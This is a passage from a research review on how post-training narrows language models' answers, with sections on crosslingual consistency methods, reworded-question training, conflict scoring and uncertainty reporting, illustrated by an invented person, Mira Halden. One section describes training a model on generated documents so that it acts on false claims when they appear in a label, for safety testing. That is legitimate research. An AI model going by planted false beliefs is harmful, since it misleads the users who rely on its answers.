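In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then sent the same prompt 200 times at a temperature of 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the odds, it answered B every time, so it was using the stated odds, but only to pick the likelier option. Across six target distributions that called for a mixture of answers, the most common answer made up between 94% and 100% of the responses.

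A higher temperature would not have fixed this. With the 70/30 instruction in the prompt, GPT-4o gave A about 2.5 million times the probability of B. Restoring the 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the service allows no more than 2. Without the instruction, the ratio was only about 665 to one, so the instruction had made the output more lopsided.

When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of 20 answers or a table of probabilities instead, GPT-4o reproduced the odds almost exactly. They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, always answering A to a 70/30 target gives an error of 0.30. The average error over five targets was 0.52 for plain sampling and 0.03 for either the list or the table. The model only had to repeat odds given in the prompt, so the low error is less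 impressive than it looks.

Survey questions are a better test of what the weights contain. Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of American adults, without giving the model the survey results. In one test, GPT-4o answered as invented respondents, each defined by six traits such as age, income and party. The researchers ran 100 combinations of respondent and question 50 times each. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of the combinations, and its most common answer made up more than 90% of the responses for 80 of them.

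A real person might also give similar answers if asked the same question 50 times, but six traits describe many people, who would disagree with each other. The pooled answers of 100 invented respondents were also far from the survey results, with an average error of 0.46. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to estimate how the population would answer, the error was 0.22. That error is still large, but the model evidently had some information about public disagreement that its individual answers did not show.

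Jang and colleagues recovered some of the missing variety by reordering the options and rewording the questions between calls, which reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing the spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. An assistant that names University A in all 50 samples from one prompt might therefore name University B if the question is worded differently.

### Predicting how annotators disagree

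Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared two ways of using a model to estimate how annotators split when labeling hate speech, emotions in online posts, and the helpfulness of chatbot responses. They either asked the model what share of annotators would apply a label, or sampled ten labels from it and counted them. Across 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the stated share was closer to the annotators' real split in 92.5% of cases on randomly chosen items, and 98.3% on the items that divided annotators most. Sampling was better at identifying the majority label.

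The comparison favours stated distributions. The sampling prompt asked for the label people would most likely choose, so a model that gave the majority label ten times out of ten was following its instructions.

The distributions that models stated were also not very accurate. On the most divisive items, the minority label had between a third and a half of the votes, so always guessing 50% would never have been off by more than 17 percentage points. Without examples in the prompt, the models' average errors ranged from 19 to 29 points, depending on the dataset and the type of model, though the 50% guess relies on knowing beforehand that these items were divisive. Models trained with RLVR did better than their RLHF counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on these items. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one checkable answer makes a model worse at representing several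 debatable answers.

### Which stage of training narrows the answers

Jang and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions to find out whether post-training causes the narrowing, again giving the odds in the prompt. The table shows the error for the 70/30 target and the average error across five targets.

| Model | 70/30 target, base | 70/30 target, post-trained | Five targets, base | Five targets, post-trained |
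|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

On average, post-training made all three models worse at following the odds. But the post-trained Llama followed the 70/30 target almost perfectly, so the collapse doesn't always happen, even on the example closest to Halden's case. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also notes that some models' answers vary more than the target distribution.

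The prompts for the base models included three worked examples, while those for the post-trained models included none, which could have affected the comparison. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and added different fractions of the weight changes that had turned the Qwen base model into an assistant. The average error rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them. By contrast, a version of the Qwen base model with extensive further training on code had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than the original's 0.203.

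In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) studied free choices, where many answers are valid and the prompt gives no odds. He gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", and repeated each request eight times per model. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, whereas 31% of people in a similar exercise named oak first. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total.

Parikh also tested open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. This table gives the average entropy of their answers in bits:

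| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.19 | 3.04 | 3.92 |
| After SFT | 1.35 | 1.87 | 2.93 |
| After DPO | 1.15 | 1.49 | 2.88 |
| After reinforcement learning | 1.09 | 1.43 | 3.00 |

For OLMo 3.1 32B, this is like going from nine equally likely answers to about two. Most of the fall came during SFT, before any training on preferences or rewards. Jang and colleagues found a more gradual change in the older OLMo 2, whose error rose from 0.236 to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. The Mistral model in their comparison had no RLHF stage, according to its public description. Rewards therefore can't be the whole explanation. SFT still trains the model to match frequencies, but those of the sample answers, which may be much less varied than web text.

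The drop at SFT also overstates how much the models' preferences changed, because base models often continue a prompt without answering it. Parikh therefore compared the probabilities of about six common answers in each category. In 68% of categories, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model already gave the highest probability to the answer most popular across all 105 models, and SFT left that figure unchanged. That answer's average share of the probability among the six or so rose from 0.44 to 0.58. By this measure, SFT strengthened an existing preference but left much of the probability on the alternatives.

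The models' favourite answer was also the most common word in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers when the models had to name a vegetable. Word counts are a poor stand-in for competing claims, but they show that models can settle on a narrow set of answers without favouring the most common ones.

SFT can even make a new answer the most common one. When asked to pick any word, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave "serendipity" in 199 answers. After SFT, it was the top answer, at 14%, although later training stages reduced this to 2%. A few SFT conversations that mention Mira Halden might similarly outweigh what a model learned about her in pretraining.

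### Whether the narrowing extends to contradictory facts

These studies test opinions, free choices and stated odds, where the prompt requests or at least allows varied answers. But a user who asks where Halden studied wants the true answer, so an assistant that always names the likelier university may be serving that user well. Jang and colleagues explicitly exclude factual recall from their conclusions.

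The closest evidence on facts comes from questions with one accepted answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested base and post-trained models on mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They sampled 50 responses per question and grouped them by meaning. In base models, the share of samples that gave the most common answer roughly matched how often that answer was right. Many post-trained models were overconfident, meaning that this share was higher than their accuracy.

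Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three related versions of Mistral 7B. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly overconfident. Compared with Parikh's results, these fit better with the theory that rewards cause the problem. The two findings are still compatible, because a model can become more certain and stay calibrated if it also becomes more accurate, whereas no choice of tree is more accurate than another.

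Post-training can also remove correct answers from a model's samples. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, asked models for the areas of 100 places, such as lakes, and sampled each question 8 to 12 times in several wordings. The share of questions for which the right figure appeared at least once fell from 95% in the base version of Gemma 3 27B to 69% in the post-trained version. The drop was smaller in Gemma 2 27B, from 82% to 77%, and in Mistral Nemo, from 90% to 87%. Khalil and Mourad describe the Gemma 3 result as forgetting, but so few samples can't show whether the model lost the facts or only became less likely to state them.

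None of these experiments measured how many documents support each answer, and a search found no comparison of base and post-trained versions of the same model on contested facts. Researchers could make this comparison by training a base model on documents that disagree about which university each of several invented people attended. The documents would be split 50/50 for some people, 70/30 for others and 90/10 for the rest. The researchers would then post-train the model on conversations that never mention these people, and test it after every stage with the same unfinished sentences and direct questions.

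The test would need to measure the probability of each university, of universities that no document names, and of refusals or other continuations. If post-training only acted like a lower temperature, a 50/50 split would stay even while a 70/30 split became more lopsided. If the model settled on one university in the 50/50 cases too, something other than frequency would be determining the answer. Results for people whose documents all name the same university would show how much post-training changes confidence in general.

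Researchers would also have to ask the model what share of the documents gives each answer, and compare its estimates with the true counts. An assistant might always name University A when asked where Halden studied, yet correctly report that about 30% of the documents name University B. Researchers would need to ask about the people whose documents all agree, too, because a model that reported a 70/30 split for everyone would be right about Halden by accident.

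## Attempts to make answers consistent or to report disagreement

Researchers who try to fix conflicting answers may want a model to give the same answer in every language and wording, or to tell the user that sources differ.

Suppose the 70 documents that place Mira Halden at University A are in English, and the 30 that place her at University B are in French. A model that answers University A in English and University B in French is inconsistent, but users who compared its answers would at least learn that her university is in dispute. If further training makes the model answer University A in both languages, it passes a consistency test, but users no longer see any sign of the dispute. A model that described the disagreement in both languages would also pass, but most of the training methods studied so far aim only for consistency.

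### Pulling two languages together

Direct consistency optimisation (DCO), a method from Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, does not need to know which answer is correct. It uses pairs of translated questions with possible answers. A frozen copy of the model gives each answer a probability in both languages, and the method combines the two into a target:

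French target ∝ French probability × (English probability)<sup>β</sup>

English has the same formula with the languages swapped and its own β. Training then moves the model's scores towards these targets.

Suppose a model gives University A a probability of 0.9 in English and 0.2 in French. With β = 1 for both languages, the product is 0.18 for University A and 0.08 for University B, so the target for University A is 0.69 in both. Liu, Qi and colleagues also let developers favour one language, which they recommend for bringing languages with little training text into line with dominant ones. With a β of 0.5 for English and 2 for French, the target for University A becomes 0.82 in English and 0.95 in French. University B's probability in French would then fall from 0.8 to 0.05, although the model has read nothing new about Halden.

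The formula also shifts probability toward the more likely answer when the languages already agree. If University A has a probability of 0.7 in both languages, its target probability with β = 1 is 0.84.

Pooling the languages works well on general-knowledge questions. Without human-annotated answers, DCO raised Qwen2.5 14B's consistency score from 68.6 to 79.2 and its accuracy in languages other than English from 58.1% to 67.7%. But each of these questions has one accepted answer, so when the model's answers differ between languages, at least one is usually wrong.

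### Accuracy, consistency and transfer

*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared DCO with other methods on 58,807 multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. The questions came from Wikidata, and each had one correct answer and three wrong ones of the same type. The researchers trained OLMo 2 7B, which had learned mainly from English, and the more multilingual Qwen2.5 7B.

Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on the correct answer in each language separately. CM-Align used a model's English answers as a guide for the other languages. The researchers' own method was a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model answered each question eight times in all 12 languages. Each set of 12 answers earned

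reward = Σ<sub>languages</sub> r + 1 if all 12 answers are correct

where r is 1 for the correct option, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for anything not on the list. The method compares a fact's rewards with each other, so a fact that the model always gets right in every language has no effect. Training therefore concentrates on facts with mixed results.

The researchers also used KLAR, a test in which the model had to write the answer without being given any options. All figures are percentages, and the accuracy column covers the nine languages with the most text.

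| Model and training | PolyFact accuracy | Same right answer in all 12 languages | Same wrong answer in all 12 | KLAR, trained languages | KLAR, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, original | 46.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 25.9 | 13.0 |
| DCO | 47.6 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 30.9 | 17.3 |
| CM-Align | 49.8 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 36.4 | 22.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 33.0 | 19.2 |
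| Qwen2.5, original | 54.2 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.1 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 50.5 | 39.9 |
| DCO | 59.4 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 47.1 | 35.9 |
| CM-Align | 57.1 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 53.3 | 39.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 59.4 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 57.1 | 44.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on PolyFact, and DCO gave the highest consistency. But DCO also made the models' wrong answers more consistent. In OLMo 2, the share of facts with the same wrong answer in all 12 languages rose from 1.5% to 4.1%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, did not have this effect. It also transferred best to KLAR in Qwen2.5, where DCO did not help. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that DCO mostly moves probability between answers the model can already reach, which helps little when a question has no answer options. Even in the best result, the model was correct in all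 12 languages for fewer than one in eight facts.

Much of the inconsistency did not come from disagreement. In one example, the original OLMo 2 ranked "London" highly in its later layers but failed to convert it into the Spanish "Londres". After reinforcement learning, the Spanish form overtook the English one. The number of neurons that responded most selectively to English also rose from 1,671 to 2,310, while the number for Bengali fell from 424 to 271. The researchers did not intervene on these neurons, so the counts don't show that the model relies more on English. If it does, it might give the English version of a disputed fact more often when answering in other languages. PolyFact can't test this because it accepts only one answer per fact, but von Rad and colleagues warn that such training could make incorrect or biased claims more consistent across languages.

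### Steering English answers towards another language

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) included facts with more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of someone with dual citizenship. Manev repeatedly sampled answers from four models in six languages and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the languages' answer distributions, which is 0 when they are identical. The average distance ranged from 0.126 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.282 between Bulgarian and Korean. Answers about occupations differed most, at 0.405, and answers about capitals least, at 0.125.

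Manev then tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in Bulgarian, German or Spanish. The simplest method was a persona prompt, an instruction to take the perspective of someone from the corresponding population. Another method, activation steering, added a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, computed from pairs of answers, one preferred in English and the other in the target language. Manev also used such pairs to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, with DPO. The table shows how far the English answers were from the target language's answers in one of three versions of the test.

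| Target language | No intervention | Persona prompt | Steering | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 |

Steering, the persona prompt and the adapter all brought the answers closer, though the changes for Spanish were not statistically significant. Steering had the worst side effects. On ordinary facts that needed no correction, one steering setting for Bulgarian made the answers worse for 182 subjects and better for only 36. The persona prompt and the adapter changed the answers on such facts very little.

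A single instruction was therefore enough to make the model give answers it usually gives in another language. Manev concludes that the inconsistency comes at least partly from which answer the model selects, rather than from missing knowledge. On a separate set of questions, the persona prompt also raised the share of culturally typical choices from 32.7% to 86.0%, while the other two methods had almost no effect. Some of that increase may be role-play, since the prompt is an explicit request for the other perspective.

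This consistency is narrower than PolyFact's, since English answers made to match German ones may still differ from Bulgarian ones. The user still sees only one version of the answer.

### Training on reworded questions

Elazar and colleagues made BERT more consistent by penalizing differences between its answers to different wordings of the same question. *Hallucination-R1* pursues the same goal with harder examples, using reinforcement learning to train a small model to reword questions. The training first rewarded rewordings that kept the meaning but varied the language, then added a reward for those that led another model to a wrong answer. A third model checked that the meaning had not changed.

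The rewordings caused errors even in much larger models. Of the questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset that GPT-5 had answered correctly, it got 9.9% wrong after one rewording and 26.0% wrong for at least one of five rewordings. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 36.8% and 73.7%.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on reworded questions from SimpleQuestions and tested it with up to eight rewordings per question. They did not train it on PopQA, a second dataset.

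| Test | SimpleQuestions, before | SimpleQuestions, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for every wording | 6.1% | 16.9% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Correct for at least one wording | 38.3% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 23.0% |

Among SimpleQuestions items that the model could answer correctly in at least one wording, the share it answered correctly in every wording rose from 16% to 48%. But the number of questions it got wrong in every wording also rose slightly. For a disputed fact, the same change could stop the model from giving the minority answer in the few wordings that used to produce it, whether or not that answer was right.

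### Keeping incompatible claims apart with labels

A model might instead keep both claims and use each in its own context. Sutradhar and Roger explored this for safety testing, where researchers may want a model to believe something false during a test without retraining it for each new claim. They used language models to generate roughly 10,000 false claims, each with a true counterpart, and hundreds of documents that treated each false claim as true.

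Every training document followed a label containing the claim that the document assumed. For example, a lament for Jupiter's Great Red Spot followed a label with the claim that the storm had vanished. The training loss covered the document but not the label. The main mixture used 1,025 claims, and documents made up 94.4% of its examples. The rest were conversations, some of which paired the original model's answers with ordinary requests that had no label, an empty label or an irrelevant one. Some documents assumed true claims, so that the model would not learn to treat a label as a sign of falsehood.

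The result depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With the label in the prompt, Qwen3 8B acted on the false claims equally often at all three rates tested. Without the label, it acted on them no more often than the untrained model at the lowest rate, 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, but began to act on them at two and four times that rate. When the label stated the true version, the model did not assert the false one at any of these rates.

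The ordinary conversations were also necessary. In a separate comparison that used only documents, the model acted on false claims when the label was absent at a rate of 0.56 even at the lowest learning rate, and 0.77 at the highest. Labeling every document therefore kept the claims separate only when other examples showed the model how to answer without a label.

With those examples and a low learning rate, the model could be trained on many documents that contradicted its original answer and still give that answer to an unlabelled question. By contrast, training on unlabelled false documents often changes the model's usual answer. But the experiment is weaker evidence that the weights held both versions, because the label contained the false claim and the model could have copied it from the prompt.

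The models seem largely to have learned a general rule for using labels. The model also accepted labels on claims it had never seen in training, and did so more often as the number of training claims grew. On simple questions, it acted on unseen claims at a rate of 0.09 before training and 0.86 after training on 10,000 claims. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed about 90% of such claims, but it followed them without naming the prompt as its source at most 20% of the time. At the higher learning rates, however, the false claims probably did enter the weights, since an unlabelled prompt did not supply them.

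Labels that don't state the claim would better test whether a model has stored both answers. Halden's documents could be labeled "edition 1" and "edition 2", with University A in one edition and University B in the other. If the model gave the right university for each label, both answers would have to come from its weights. However, ordinary web pages rarely have such reliable labels, and a user would have to know which label to ask for.

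### Scoring whether an answer admits a conflict

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether a response acknowledges disagreement in the documents it is based on. A language model splits the response into short claims, then checks each claim against every document separately and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first score is the share of claims in conflict. The second is the average, over all claims, of

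contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better. Suppose a model writes about Halden from ten documents, seven that name University A as the place she studied and three that name University B. The claim "she studied at University A" conflicts with three of the ten documents, so its ratio is 0.3. The claim "most sources name University A, but some name University B" should have a ratio of 0, because each document supports part of it and partial support counts as support.

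The method correctly identified whether a claim was in conflict in 93.5% of 2,293 test cases. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to faulty labels in the test data.

Three models then wrote reports from conflicting web pages on 100 contentious topics. With no special instructions, 51% to 54% of the claims in the reports were in conflict. Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and point out conflicts hardly helped. The share fell from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 52.7% to 51.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano, but rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3 32B.

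These figures may understate how openly the reports discussed disagreement. If a report says in one sentence that a newspaper names University A and in the next that a biography names University B, the method may extract two one-sided claims and count both as conflicts, even though the report attributed each to its source. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues suggest this may be one reason stronger instructions did not improve the scores.

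Telling a model about the conflicts can also help it choose an answer. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for a prompt that only urged the model to pay attention to the evidence. But it sometimes pushed a model towards a mistaken majority view. One model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, though importing and selling it are not, then changed its answer because several documents said otherwise.

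All of this concerns inter-context conflicts. To adapt the score to parametric knowledge, researchers could train a model on the 100 documents about Halden, ask it about her without including the documents in the prompt, and give the documents only to the scorer.

### Training a model to report alternatives from memory

A search found no study that trained a model to report from memory that its training documents disagree. The closest methods train or prompt models to describe their own uncertainty.

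Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, used reinforcement learning to make Qwen3 8B list several answers in one response, each with a confidence. The reward was

number of correct answers − (1/K) Σ<sub>i</sub> (q<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where K is the number of answers, q<sub>i</sub> is the stated confidence in answer i, and c<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. On a medical test that asked for three possible diagnoses, this raised the average number of correct ones from 0.65 to 0.77, compared with sampling three times from a model trained to give one answer and its confidence. However, accuracy on a single selected diagnosis was lower, at 43% instead of 55%.

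Such a list might mention both of Halden's universities, but the confidences would mean something different from the document counts. If the majority version were right for 95% of similar people, the reward would train the model to state 0.95 for University A and 0.05 for University B. The user would not learn that 30% of the documents name University B.

Another approach is to have a model summarise the answers it might give. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) found that even reasoning models struggled to do this directly, but could produce faithful summaries after sampling many answers. They also describe earlier work that trained a model on GPT-4's summaries of its samples so that it could write such summaries itself. But if post-training has made University B too unlikely to appear among the samples, the summary will omit it.

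*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how well ten sampled answers agreed. The stated confidence can warn a user that the model is unsure, but it doesn't show which answers conflict. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to present several defensible perspectives, but on questions of values rather than on facts where records conflict.

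Researchers could try such training with documents about invented people. They could reward a model for correctly reporting how the documents split on some of these people, then ask it about others whose documents were equally familiar but weren't used in the reward. If the model also reported accurately on the second group, including people whose documents all agreed, that would show it had kept the information and learned to express it.
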